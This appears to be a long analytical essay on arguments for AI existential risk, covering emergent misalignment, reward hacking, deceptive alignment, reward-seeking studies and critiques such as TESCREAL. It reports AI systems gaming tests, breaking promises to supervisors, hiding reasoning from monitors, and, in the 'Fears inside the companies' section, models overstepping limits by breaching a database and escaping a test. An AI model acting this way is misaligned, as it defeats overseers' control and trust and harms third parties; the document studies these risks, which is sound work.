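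*Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) disputes the view that the model adopts a villain's character. It gave models a questionnaire about moral values while they played eight toxic characters, including a vengeful prison guard. The characters scored low on care and fairness. Models trained on insecure code still scored high on both, and their scores for other values went up, so they matched none of the eight. This fits a breakdown of the Assistant better than its replacement by a villain. However, testing eight invented characters can't rule out every villain, and a questionnaire measures a model's stated values more than its behavior.

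The insecure-code experiment shows that training on a narrow task can change a model's general behaviour, which is a reason to doubt that good behaviour will carry over to new conditions. The result also conflicts with the scenario in Yudkowsky's fragility-of-value argument, in which a machine loses one value and keeps the rest. In these models, traits seem to improve or worsen together, so training that improves one may improve others.

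The experiment provides much less evidence about superintelligence. Betley's model openly stated bad intentions when asked, whereas an AI planning Bostrom's treacherous turn would hide them. Evans described the answers as incoherent because the same question could get a kind reply or a cruel one. Nobody showed that the model had a lasting goal or could carry out a long plan. GPT-4o was more susceptible than two smaller OpenAI models, but three models are too few to establish that susceptibility increases with capability.

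### What writing about AI does to AI

If models take their idea of an AI from what people write, warnings about hostile AI may have helped to create it. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Alignment Pretraining*, and say that the essays by janus and nostalgebraist influenced their design. They trained 6.9-billion-parameter models from scratch on about 550 billion tokens of text. One model learned from ordinary text, and another from text with most writing about AI filtered out. Two more learned from ordinary text plus synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, in which AIs faced high-stakes decisions. The AIs behaved badly in one model's documents and well in the other's.

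The team then gave the models 4,174 questions, each describing an imaginary situation and two possible actions. In one, an AI is designing its successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. Claude Opus 4.5 wrote the questions from articles and textbooks about AI safety. The synthetic documents covered situations from the article-based questions but not the textbook-based ones.

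| Training text | Misaligned choices, article questions | Misaligned choices, textbook questions |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% |
| With most writing about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| With added stories of badly behaved AIs | 51% | 40% |
| With added stories of well-behaved AIs | 9% | 6% |

The good examples had by far the largest effect. They also worked on textbook questions, for which the models had seen no matching documents, so the models hadn't just memorised the answers. The evidence that bad examples do harm is weaker. A model that picked at random would choose the misaligned action half the time, so a rise from 45% to 51% only reaches the level of guessing, and there was no rise on textbook questions. The drop after filtering is better evidence that ordinary writing about AI makes models choose the misaligned action more often.

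The differences partly survived later training. After Tice and colleagues trained all four models as assistants and instructed them to be helpful, honest and harmless, the ordinary model still chose the misaligned action on 34% of article questions, compared with 9% for the model trained on good examples. The model trained on text about badly behaved AIs now did better than the ordinary one. Perhaps later training can correct a fault more easily when the model already represents it clearly. Bad examples did have a lasting effect in some versions of the experiment that added them near the end of pretraining.

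These models were far less capable than the best of 2026, and the team trained only one of each kind, so it couldn't measure how much results vary by chance. The models answered questions about what an AI should do but had no chance to act, and a superintelligence that wanted to hide its goals would also choose the aligned answers. The study is therefore good evidence that training text shapes the character a model produces, but it can't show that this character would stay in control of a system powerful enough to resist correction.

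It does suggest that people don't need to stop writing about the dangers of AI. Adding good examples worked much better than removing discussion of AI, and adding them only in the last tenth of pretraining gave most of the benefit. Models trained with the good examples scored 2 to 4 percentage points lower, on average, across seven tests of general ability. But the examples didn't protect models from emergent misalignment. A model trained on millions of stories about trustworthy AIs could still turn malicious when someone fine-tuned it on a narrow set of bad answers.

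## Training by reward and the return of goal-directed systems

A pretrained model can play many characters but has no task of its own, so developers use reinforcement learning to make it useful. This training favours whatever gets a high score, which revives the worry that people would build machines that pursue results in ways nobody wanted. Text prediction had made that worry seem dated.

### From human ratings to automatic checks

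*How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data* (2026) lists the usual sources of the score: a person's judgement, a second model trained to predict such judgements, a language model used as a judge, or an automatic check.

In 2017 Paul Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind used human judgement to teach a simulated figure to do a backflip, because nobody knew how to write a formula for a good one. People watched pairs of short clips of the figure and picked the better clip. The figure learned the backflip from about 900 of these choices.

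OpenAI applied the method to GPT-3 in 2022. People ranked the model's answers, and a reward model learned to predict their rankings. If the reward model gives two answers the scores r_A and r_B, it predicts that a person will prefer answer A with probability

1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

A one-point lead in the reward model's score means a 73% chance that a rater will prefer that answer, and a three-point lead means a 95% chance. The language model then wrote new answers, the reward model scored them, and training made high-scoring answers more likely. Raters preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than 100 times as large.

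Developers usually subtract a penalty from the reward when the model drifts from its earlier habits. Suppose a model starts out giving a polite answer 10% of the time and a rude one 90% of the time, and politeness earns one extra point. The best trade-off is to be polite 23% of the time with a full-strength penalty, and 94% of the time with a penalty one-fifth as strong. The strength of the penalty therefore controls how much of the character learned from human text the model keeps after training.

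Training on human ratings rewards whatever raters like, which isn't always what helps them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o because it flattered users. *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026), a report for MIRI, describes a reward model that OpenAI built to give ChatGPT a "nerdy" personality. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning them.

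Automatic checks became much more important after OpenAI released o1, its first reasoning model, in September 2024. The Chinese company DeepSeek published a similar method the following January. Its R1-Zero model wrote out its reasoning at length, and a program checked the final answer. The model's score on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 71.0% without any human ratings.

Companies then trained agents in much the same way on tasks such as repairing software. The reward often depends only on the outcome, such as whether the repaired software passes its tests. If nobody grades the steps in between, training reinforces any method that earns the reward.

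### How a cheat takes over

Reward hacking means getting a high score in a way the developers didn't intend. Suppose a model is asked to write a program that counts the days between two dates, and its reward depends on three tests. It could write a program that calculates the answer, accounting for leap years, or one that only stores the expected answers for the three pairs of dates in the tests. The second program is useless for any other dates, but the model gets the same reward for it.

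Suppose the model cheats in 2% of its attempts and passes every time it does. In the other 98% it tries to solve the problem and passes one time in ten. If each round of training makes an approach more common in proportion to its average reward, the odds of cheating rise tenfold every round.

| Rounds of training | Share of attempts that cheat | Share of attempts that pass |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 12% |
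| 1 | 17% | 25% |
| 2 | 67% | 70% |
| 3 | 95% | 96% |
| 4 | 99.5% | 99.6% |

Someone who looked only at the last column would think the model had learned to program. If the task were easier and honest attempts passed nine times in ten, cheating would take about 37 rounds to make up half of all attempts. In real training, honest skill improves too, but Rogero cites a benchmark on which some models that didn't cheat on standard tasks cheated on harder versions.

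In *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) deliberately trained an open model, Llama 3.3 70B, on 103 programming problems with incorrect tests, so that honest, correct solutions would fail. They also gave it hints about possible cheats, such as storing the expected answers or ending the program before any test could run. In the runs where the model learned to cheat, it cheated in nearly every attempt by the end of training.

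Commercial models cheat too, and telling them not to has had little effect. In 2025, a model cheated in 80% of its attempts at one task, according to METR figures that Rogero reproduces. The rate was 70% when the instructions included "Please do not reward hack", and 95% when they told the model to use methods the task's designer had probably intended. Studies differ on whether more capable models cheat more often, but the cheating has become more elaborate.

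### Inner misalignment

In the dates example, the developers wanted a working program but mistakenly rewarded passing tests. "Risks from Learned Optimization" (2019), by Evan Hubinger and colleagues, described a problem that could remain even if the reward were perfect. Because training selects for behaviour, two goals that lead to the same behaviour throughout training earn the same reward, as with Hibbard's machine for recognising happiness. The reward therefore can't determine which goal forms.

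Hubinger's team focused on trained systems that themselves search for ways to achieve some objective. Such a system is inner misaligned if its objective differs from the one that training rewarded. Outer misalignment is a mismatch between the reward and what the developers want.

In one video game, for example, researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that was always at the right-hand end of the level. When they later moved the coin, the agent ran to the right anyway. It had learned to go right, which had earned the same reward during training as going for the coin.

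Hubinger's team was most worried about a system that has the wrong goal and understands that it is in training. It could earn high rewards to avoid being changed, then pursue its own goal later. They called this deceptive alignment. It is Bostrom's treacherous turn, with an explanation of how the system might have acquired its hidden goal.

The score itself is another goal that fits the training. In "Reward Is Not the Optimization Target" (2022), Alex Turner argued against assuming that a trained system will have this goal. Reward strengthens whatever processes in the network led to it, and a system can keep earning reward without having it as a goal or even representing it. A model that always skips difficult tests out of habit is reward hacking, but it isn't necessarily representing its reward.

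### Measuring whether a model seeks reward

*Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026), a study by Apollo Research and OpenAI, tested this directly. It defined reward-seeking as how much a model's behaviour depends on what the model believes its grader rewards. The grader is whatever process scores the model's output.

A capable model might recognise a test if it were simply told what its grader rewards, so the researchers trained two copies of a model, each on thousands of invented articles, memos and textbooks. One copy learned that the grader rewards finishing the task, while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. The other learned the reverse.

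Researchers ran the main honesty test on an earlier and a later version of OpenAI's o3, both saved during its reinforcement learning. Each version had to promise a supervisor not to use a restricted tool, but could then finish its programming task only by using that tool.

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards finishing | Broke the promise, believing the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
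|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Later | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The later model's honesty depended far more on what it believed would score well. Even in trivial matters of programming style, the models increasingly followed the grader's supposed preference over the users' or the developers'. Training a model to cheat strengthened this tendency further. In an open model, gpt-oss-120b, the average shift towards the grader's preference rose from 33 to 86 percentage points. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, the team's shorter account, reports that a second model, Kimi K2.5, changed much less.

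This is good evidence that reward-seeking can grow during training and affect whether a model keeps its word. These versions of o3 had received no safety training, though, so the figures don't describe the product OpenAI released. The trend also varied from test to test. A model that follows its grader today might do so because it values the score or because it wants to protect some other goal, and the experiment can't distinguish between these motives.

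It is less clear how far cheating spreads to behaviour unrelated to tests. In Jose and Stastny's experiment, models that learned to cheat also became more willing to deceive users and to frame a colleague for an offence. When the instructions said cheating was acceptable in this case, models still learned to cheat but otherwise behaved much like models that never had. This result fits the persona theory, as do the insecure-code experiments in which users asked for the flaws.

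Golechha, Black and Bloom, at the UK's AI Security Institute, found a less consistent pattern in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*. When they described the cheats in the instructions, a cheating version of the 32-billion-parameter Olmo model framed a colleague in 27% of trials, but gave bad answers to only 1.2% of one set of general questions. Gpt-oss-120b hardly changed. Cheating can therefore lead to other bad behaviour, but nobody can yet reliably predict when.

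### What evolution can and can't show

Pessimists' favourite evidence for inner misalignment is that natural selection favoured reproduction but produced people who use contraception. Sperm banks pay their donors, whereas a man who wanted descendants above all else would be willing to pay to donate.

In 2022 the AI researcher Quintin Pope objected to comparing evolution with AI training. Natural selection shaped genes rather than training brains directly. Genes build a brain with inborn rewards, such as sweetness and company, and the brain then learns what to value over one lifetime. Pope thought that this lifetime of learning was the proper counterpart to training an AI. Within a lifetime, rewards and the resulting values correspond fairly well. People who find sugar rewarding, for example, do come to like sweets. The use of contraception is not a case of people learning to value descendants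 and later abandoning that goal.

Turner, who worked with Pope on how people acquire values, pointed out that genes have no easy way to install a goal like "leave descendants". The brain has to learn what a descendant is, and the genes can't specify in advance where in the brain that concept will form. The human genome also has little room for detail. It holds about 6 billion bits of information, while a brain has something like 100 trillion connections, or about 16,000 connections for each bit.

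In "AI Is Easy to Control" (2023), Nora Belrose and Pope argued that developers can shape AI far more effectively than natural selection shaped humans. Developers can adjust every number in a network directly, choose everything it learns from, and test it in thousands of invented situations before releasing it. Belrose and Pope put the chance of an AI takeover at about 1%.

Defenders of the analogy reply that they need only one case in which a strong and consistent reward failed to produce the matching goal. Better tools don't remove the underlying difficulty. Training can reach every number in a network, but it changes each one according to its effect on the score. If a goal differs from the intended one only in situations that never come up in training, the difference doesn't affect the score.

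The objections do succeed against using evolution to estimate how often training will go wrong, because natural selection had no goal and no way to notice a mistake. The coin-collecting agent is better evidence because ordinary AI training produced it, but it also shows how developers can prevent such failures. If they vary the coin's position during training, "go right" no longer reliably earns the reward. This remedy works only for differences that developers think of, and it can't easily catch a reward-seeker, which would adapt to each new test.

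### The pessimists' case for trained systems

Yudkowsky's "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" (2022) makes 43 numbered points, and a hand-written seed AI plays almost no part in them. Its main argument begins with the point that developers must train a system where failure is survivable, then rely on it where failure isn't. Because of inner misalignment, good behaviour in training may not carry over. Yudkowsky expected ability to carry over better, because a system's false beliefs are corrected when plans based on them fail, while nothing similar corrects a bad goal.

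He also doubted that looking inside networks would solve the problem. If developers train a model against the bad thoughts their instruments detect, they also train it to have bad thoughts the instruments miss. He said he would accept an imperfect solution, meaning a method for using a powerful AI that had less than a 50% chance of killing more than a billion people.

Christiano agreed with much of the list, but he thought Yudkowsky conflated the claim that people may have to succeed the first time an AI could defeat them with the claim that they can learn nothing from earlier failures. Events have since supported Christiano on this point, as they have Garfinkel, because reward hacking gives researchers many real, survivable failures to study. Researchers have not yet found a reliable fix for it.

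Yudkowsky and Soares wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) for general readers. They argue that AI systems are grown rather than crafted, because engineers understand the procedure that adjusts the numbers inside a model but not what those numbers end up doing. A system that gets around obstacles will succeed at more tasks, so training for success produces something that behaves as though it wants things. They expect its wants to be a by-product of training that nobody chose, much as evolution selected people for finding energy and left them with a taste for sweeteners that contain none. They think a superintelligence with strange wants would use up the resources people need to live. The title's claim covers superintelligence built with anything like current methods, and the book allows that a much deeper understanding could make superintelligence safe.

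They compare the task to launching a space probe, which engineers can test for years on the ground but can't repair once it has left.

This version keeps Bostrom's arbitrary goal and convergent means, and attributes the goal to training instead of a badly written instruction. That is an improvement because the explanation applies to existing systems. But showing that an AI will have some unintended goals is much easier than showing that nobody could survive them. The philosopher William MacAskill, reviewing the book, objected that an imperfectly aligned AI needn't want to take over. A model that cares somewhat too much about test scores and somewhat about people is misaligned, but very different from the book's superintelligence. The argument holds only if training removes or overwhelms the decent motives as the model becomes more capable.

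### Byrnes and Amodei on human-like AI

Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher who studies how brains learn, argues for why this would happen. In *Foom & Doom 2* (Byrnes, 2025), he accepts that language models mostly seem nice and thinks it implausible that the niceness is fake. He attributes it to the models getting most of their ability by imitating people, who usually aren't trying to deceive anyone when they write kindly.

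Byrnes illustrates the importance of imitation with a difficult mathematical proof. An untrained network might produce it with a probability of 10^−50. Pretraining might raise this to 0.1%, training on ratings to 1%, and training with automatic checks to 30%. He admits the figures are partly made up. On a logarithmic scale, pretraining accounts for about 95% of the improvement, but this overstates its practical importance, since a customer would care mostly about the last step, from 1% to 30%.

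Byrnes expects reward training to erode a pretrained model's niceness. Suppose 60% of the model's tendencies are reliably kind, 2% are kind only until betrayal benefits the model, and 38% are rude or confused. Training on human ratings can remove the last group, but raters can't tell the other two apart, so the model ends up about 97% reliably kind and 3% treacherous. Training on automatic checks then rewards success by any means, which increases the treacherous share.

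Byrnes is more worried about a later kind of AI that learns as brains do, by trial, reward and planning, without imitating anyone. In *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (Byrnes, 2026; ASI means artificial superintelligence), he argues that an AI can do impressive things only by copying people or by searching for actions that achieve its goals. That search, he says, is ruthless unless developers build in a reason for it not to be. For example, an AI rewarded when people are happy may drug them. Evolution gave humans social instincts that restrain them, and Byrnes is trying to work out how to write something similar into an AI's reward. He is less pessimistic than Yudkowsky partly because he thinks developers will be able to choose such drives.

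He doubts that imitation could ever lead to superintelligence, and thinks any method that took language models that far would have to rely on the same ruthless search. A commenter on his essay made the good objection that a model that starts from human imitation might get better at pursuing goals while its goals stayed recognisably human, since most people pursue long-term goals without being ruthless.

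Recent progress makes Byrnes's distinction harder to maintain. An unreleased Claude model has proved the Riemann hypothesis, which no human had managed in more than 150 years, so language models with heavy further training can already go beyond what they could have copied. A proof in an established field still falls far short of the centuries of open-ended invention he has in mind. But if reward training accounts for the advance, his own argument implies that people should worry more about language models and less about a future successor.

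In "The Adolescence of Technology" (January 2026), Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, called misalignment a real risk that would not be easy to deal with, but rejected the argument that training leads inevitably, or even probably, to an AI that seeks power. He thought this argument assumed a machine with a single narrow goal, whereas in Anthropic's experience models had complicated, human-like psychologies. In his view, such models could still go badly wrong, for instance by imitating rebellious machines from fiction or taking a moral idea so far that it justified killing people.

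Amodei and Byrnes agree on much of the evidence from current models. They disagree about whether a model's decent character can survive much more reward training, and no experiment on today's systems can settle that. Amodei knows the models better than almost anyone, but he also runs a company that sells them. In January he considered it unrealistic to stop or greatly slow the technology. By September he had published an essay on pacing its development.

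### Fears inside the companies

Events in 2026 show how goal-directed these systems have become. Anthropic investigated four incidents in which it had given Claude models a hacking exercise and told them they had no internet access, but had connected them to the internet by mistake. One model, Claude Mythos 5, set out to publish a malicious software package. It needed an email address to do so and a phone number to get the address, so it looked for cryptocurrency to pay for the number. When this failed, it found a free email service. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used a password or key from one of them to enter a security company's database.

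Omohundro's chess robot, which robs banks to buy processors, now seems less far-fetched, although Claude sought resources only for the exercise. Anthropic found no sign of a goal beyond the assigned task in any of the four incidents. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. Training can evidently reduce this kind of recklessness, although Anthropic says reward hacking gets harder to reduce as models advance. Several research groups have also found models resisting human oversight in tests.

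On 24 November 2026 the news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a report based on more than two dozen sources. According to the report, many employees no longer believed that their companies could safely release their strongest models, which had been difficult or impossible to control in internal tests. The sources blamed reinforcement learning in particular, because more capable models get better at gaming their rewards, including by getting around safety measures. They also said that the most advanced models sometimes hid their reasoning or wrote a misleading version of it for the people monitoring them.

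Some of the employees thought the problem was fixable, and others wanted the companies to stop training new models. The employees also debated whether the companies should keep their strongest models for internal use. Several feared that executives would put profit ahead of safety.

An OpenAI spokesperson told Mills the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said the company might slow down or hold back even if doing so hurt it, and that it had already delayed pretraining a recent model to improve security. The spokesperson added that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe".

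The sources were anonymous and the article gives no test results, so outsiders can't tell how often the models misbehaved or how badly. But the employees have seen systems that nobody else has, and their complaint about reward training matches what researchers have published about weaker systems. Anthropic's warning about internal use is also well founded, since in July unreleased OpenAI models broke out of a test and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, apparently to cheat on the test.

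## What the origins of the argument say about its truth

The idea of existential risk from AI spread from a small group, most of them atheists and many of them libertarians, to the founders and funders of the companies now building AI. Some critics think this history is a reason to discount the idea.

Judging a claim purely by where it came from is the genetic fallacy. The chemist August Kekulé said that the ring shape of the benzene molecule came to him in a daydream about a snake biting its own tail. Daydreams are a poor guide to chemistry, but chemists accept the ring shape because later measurements confirmed it.

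A debunking argument is more careful. It tries to show that whatever produced a belief would have produced it even if it were false. If a car's fuel gauge is stuck on full, the reading gives the driver no reason to think there is petrol in the tank, although there might be. Applied to AI, the argument goes like this:

1. People came to believe in existential risk from AI through a particular culture.
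2. That culture would have produced the belief whether or not it was true.
3. So the belief lacks support.

Fear of AI in this culture is evidence of danger only to the extent that fewer members would be afraid if the danger weren't real. Suppose someone puts the chance of serious danger at 10%, then meets a member who fears AI. If 90% of members would fear AI when the danger was real and 80% would when it wasn't, the meeting should raise the estimate only to 11%. If just 20% would fear AI when the danger wasn't real, the estimate should rise to 33%.

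Even a culture completely insensitive to the truth can produce good arguments, and readers can check those without trusting the people who made them. For example, they don't need to know Omohundro's politics to assess his argument that a chess-playing robot would resist being unplugged because it could then win no more games. Origins matter more where an argument relies on judgement. Carlsmith gave a 40% chance that building safe systems would prove much harder than building attractive but dangerous ones. He did not calculate that number, so readers have to ask what besides the evidence might have raised or lowered it.

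The first premise is only partly true. The early safety community did the most to develop and spread the idea, but Wiener had warned about the "dominance of the machine" decades earlier, in 1960 (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*).

### The TESCREAL account

The computer scientist Timnit Gebru and the philosopher Émile Torres gave the best-known account of this culture in a 2024 paper. Their acronym, TESCREAL, stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Singularitarians expect superhuman machine intelligence to transform the world fairly soon, and modern cosmists want people to merge with technology and spread through space. The Rationalists are the community around *LessWrong*. Effective altruists use evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good, and longtermists think effects on the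 distant future are among the most important ethical considerations.

In Truthdig's *The Acronym Behind Our Wildest AI Dreams and Nightmares*, Torres argues that these movements form a single bundle because each grew out of earlier ones and many of the same people shaped several of them. In Torres's account, their members hope technology will bring abundance, immortality and a vast civilisation in space, and see AGI as the quickest way to get there. Torres traces the fear of AI to members who worried that this plan might backfire. Like some scholars of religion, Torres also sees the movements as a substitute for faith.

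The paper's most serious charge is about eugenics, the attempt to improve the human population by controlling who has children. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, says the values behind much of the pursuit of AGI are rooted in the British and American eugenics movement, and that the movement's racism and other prejudices remain widespread among people building AGI. Torres's evidence includes Julian Huxley, an early transhumanist who was president of the British Eugenics Society from 1959 to 1962, and a racist email about intelligence that Bostrom sent to the Extropian list in the 1990s. Bostrom apologised for the email in 2023, but Torres thinks he did not withdraw its claim about race.

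Torres also quotes a passage from Bostrom's *Existential Risks* about the possibility that less intellectually talented people will have more children, until humanity becomes "less brainy but more fertile". Bostrom added that IQ scores had in fact risen sharply over the previous century, which makes the passage less alarming than the quotation suggests. He also wrote that genetic engineering would probably make the problem irrelevant. Torres calls that kind of enhancement liberal eugenics, so the connection Torres draws is real.

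In *The "TESCREAL" Bungle*, Brennan accepts that the people Torres describes share some unusual assumptions, such as that the future will soon get very strange. American Republicans and Democrats would also seem to have a lot in common to a medieval peasant. But Brennan objects that Torres treats anyone who holds one of these beliefs as holding all of them, when plenty of effective altruists worry about AI without wanting to become posthuman.

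Torres's definition makes this problem worse. It counts anyone linked to more than one of the seven ideologies as a TESCREAList, so someone who is a transhumanist and a cosmist could qualify, and so could someone who is a Rationalist and an effective altruist, even though the two have no ideology in common.

Other critics dispute the history. The philosopher Seth Lazar called the account highly polemical and said that it ignores strands in the history of AI that don't fit. Eli Sennesh and James Hughes, who are on the technology-friendly left, compared it to a conspiracy theory and argued that each of these philosophies also has a progressive wing. In the 1950s, before the bundle existed, John McCarthy and his colleagues already wanted to build a machine with general intelligence.

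Gebru and Torres were mainly trying to explain why people want to build AGI. Other critics have used their account against the fear of AI. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) reports that some researchers in AI ethics think these origins undermine the "moral and intellectual legitimacy" of work on alignment. The TESCREAL account supports this debunking argument less well than it seems to. Torres's bundle includes both Yudkowsky, who expects AI to kill everyone, and the accelerationist Marc Andreessen, who thinks this very unlikely. If the same culture produces both opinions, belonging to it can't be enough to explain either of them. Yudkowsky himself went from the hopeful view to the fearful one while remaining a transhumanist.

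The culture might explain their shared assumption that very powerful AI is possible and coming soon. Doubting the assumption because of its origins was reasonable in 2000, when little supported it except trends in computing and people's enthusiasm, but is poorly justified now that anyone can test what the systems do.

The fear doesn't depend on longtermism either, although Torres argues that longtermism makes the loss of trillions of future people seem worse than eight billion deaths. A 1% chance of killing everyone alive today means 80 million expected deaths, so someone who gives no weight to future people would still have good reason to prevent it.

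### How the community makes and spreads knowledge

Knowing how the culture handles its beliefs helps in judging whether it would have kept them even if they were false. *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed et al., 2024) studies the field as an "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. It covers web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, safety research, and prize competitions. Its introduction describes a hypothetical computer science student who joins a reading group, reads *Superintelligence*, takes a job at an AI company because of it, and keeps learning about safety from the same community's forums. Funding often came from inside the movement too. In 2022 the FTX Future Fund, financed by the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried, gave large grants to the movement's organisations before his exchange went bankrupt.

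*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Ahmed et al., 2026) found that the community relied heavily on trust and reputation, and that its close networks and shared jargon risked producing a monoculture. Selection can also produce a monoculture, even if everyone is honest. Suppose 1,000 students read the arguments, 200 find them convincing and those 200 go to work in AI safety. A later survey of the field would find near-total agreement, even though four out of five students who read the arguments were unconvinced.

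The community also made some efforts to correct itself. In September 2022 the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would substantially change its estimates about AI. But its own staff had set those estimates, and the fund collapsed two months later. Garfinkel's criticism also came from within the community, and he didn't have to leave over it.

Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* suggests that by working outside universities, AI safety researchers escaped some of academia's bad habits and perhaps lost some of its strengths. *What Is AI Safety?* (Harding and Kirk-Giannini, 2025) points out that the limits of a field determine what its members are expected to read and whom politicians consult as experts. The paper argues that "AI safety" should include work on bias and privacy as well as on catastrophe.

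Much safety research has no obvious connection to the early community. *AI Safety for Everyone* (Gyevnar and Kasirzadeh, 2025) reviewed 383 papers, mostly peer-reviewed, and found that the largest group dealt with noisy data and unusual inputs. Others dealt with keeping control of a system or stopping it from exploring in dangerous ways, which are ordinary engineering problems. This is evidence that people outside the early community also find AI systems hard to make reliable, but not that they expect an existential catastrophe.

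Ahmed's team describes a mechanism that could sustain a false belief, so the second premise is worth taking seriously. But the same forums, grants and reading groups could spread a true belief just as well, and the study didn't try to determine whether the belief they spread was true.

### What the academic papers leave out

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined the arguments themselves, looking for undefended assumptions in academic papers. In September 2024 they searched two large academic databases, Scopus and Web of Science, and found 233 results, including 45 duplicates. They kept 110 papers after reading the abstracts and 81 after reading the full texts. At least two of the three researchers read each one.

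Bareis and colleagues found that many papers treated AI as a rival to humans and measured its progress by contests such as chess. A considerable share linked the loss of control to machines becoming conscious or sentient, usually without explaining how this would happen. Estimates of probabilities and dates were very common, and the researchers suspect that such numbers make speculation look like expertise. Almost no paper discussed the chips, money, companies and politics that AI depends on.

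These are fair criticisms of the papers, but they apply less well to the arguments that have mattered most. Neither Omohundro's robot nor Carlsmith's six premises require a conscious machine. The complaint about chips is more important, since a shortage of computing power could slow or prevent an intelligence explosion. Supporters and critics have argued about this since at least 2008, but mostly in blog posts, books and reports, which the search excluded. Bareis and colleagues chose peer-reviewed papers because they expected more rigorous arguments there. They acknowledge that this leaves out some scientific views, but on this subject it leaves out much of the case.

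The review also makes at least one mistake about that wider debate. It says Hanson and Yudkowsky argued that advanced AI depends mainly on a single unprecedented idea, but in their debate Hanson argued that progress comes from many small ones.

Bareis and colleagues conclude that these futures are closer to "wishful worries", problems it would be nice to have, than to plausible developments that policymakers should prioritise. Their evidence doesn't support so strong a conclusion. An assumption can be true even if an author fails to defend it, and gaps in 81 papers can't show how a powerful AI would behave.

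The popular sceptical arguments have gaps too. Critics had mostly made them in the press without setting out the premises, so *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) reconstructed three of them. The best known is the distraction argument, according to which talk of extinction distracts people from the harm that AI does now by increasing hype and investment, giving technology executives too much influence over policy, and turning attention to future risks.

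Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the investment in generative AI. Funding grew almost eightfold from 2022, to $25.2 billion, but ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for both the funding and the worry. They also note that many academics, politicians and others with no stake in an AI company signed the Center for AI Safety's 2023 statement on extinction risk. This weakens the distraction argument but doesn't refute it, since there could be an effect that they found no evidence of.

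The argument is about whether people should talk about the risk, not whether it exists. Talking about a risk can distract people even when the risk is real. The other two arguments Swoboda and colleagues consider concern human frailty and people's chances to intervene before AI becomes dangerous. The argument about intervention bears directly on the size of the risk, as Garfinkel's point about early warnings did.

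### What AI researchers say in surveys

A survey can reach experts who never belonged to the early safety community. In 2023 Katja Grace and colleagues contacted researchers who had recently published at leading AI conferences and journals, and 2,778 of them, about 15%, replied. The team gave different respondents different questions about extinction. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the results for the broadest question, and *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) reports the mean for a version limited to the next 100 years.

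| What respondents estimated the chance of | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|
| Future AI advances causing human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment | 5% | 16.2% |
| The same, within the next 100 years | 5% | 14.4% |
| Human inability to control future advanced AI causing the same outcome | 10% | 19.4% |

The means are higher than the medians because a minority gave very high answers. The last row should not be higher than the first, because a failure to control AI is only one way for AI to cause this outcome. Mentioning loss of control probably made the outcome easier to imagine. The wording alone doubled the median, so 5% is not a precise measurement of expert opinion.

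The low response rate would skew the results if worried researchers were more likely to reply. Depending on the question, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction. If people with that view were twice as likely as others to reply, the true share would be between 23% and 34%, still a large minority of the field.

Self-selection can have a much bigger effect than this. Before a public event on AI risk at Harvard, researchers asked the audience a slightly altered version of the first question, and the mean answer was 50.5%.

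*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a newer survey in which more than half of the AI researchers questioned favoured slowing or stopping the development of the most advanced systems. This suggests that concern is now common, but the survey measured support for a policy, and someone could want a slowdown because of unemployment or cyberattacks and still think extinction very unlikely.

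These surveys are evidence against the idea that only one subculture believes in the risk. They are weaker evidence that the risk is real, because knowing how to train a model doesn't make someone good at predicting the future of civilisation, and many respondents may have picked up the idea from the news.

### Did the converts reach the view independently?

Agreement among experts is much stronger evidence when they reach it independently. Suppose an expert is twice as likely to be worried if the danger is real as if it isn't. If three experts each become worried independently, someone who thought there was a 10% chance that the danger was real should raise that estimate to 47%. If two of the experts are only repeating the third, the estimate should rise to 18%.

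An extreme case is *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 models from 33 developers the broadest question from the 2023 survey. The models learned from much of the same writing, so their answers are far from 241 independent opinions.

Geoffrey Hinton, one of the inventors of modern neural networks, is the best-known convert. He left Google in May 2023, mainly so that he could criticise the technology freely. He had expected machines more intelligent than people to be 30 to 50 years away or more, but changed his mind after comparing artificial networks with brains. Thousands of copies of a digital model can each learn something different and then share all of it, which people can't do. He based this judgement on his own decades of work, but when he explains why such machines might take control, he says that control is a useful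 step towards almost any goal, which Omohundro and Bostrom had argued years before.

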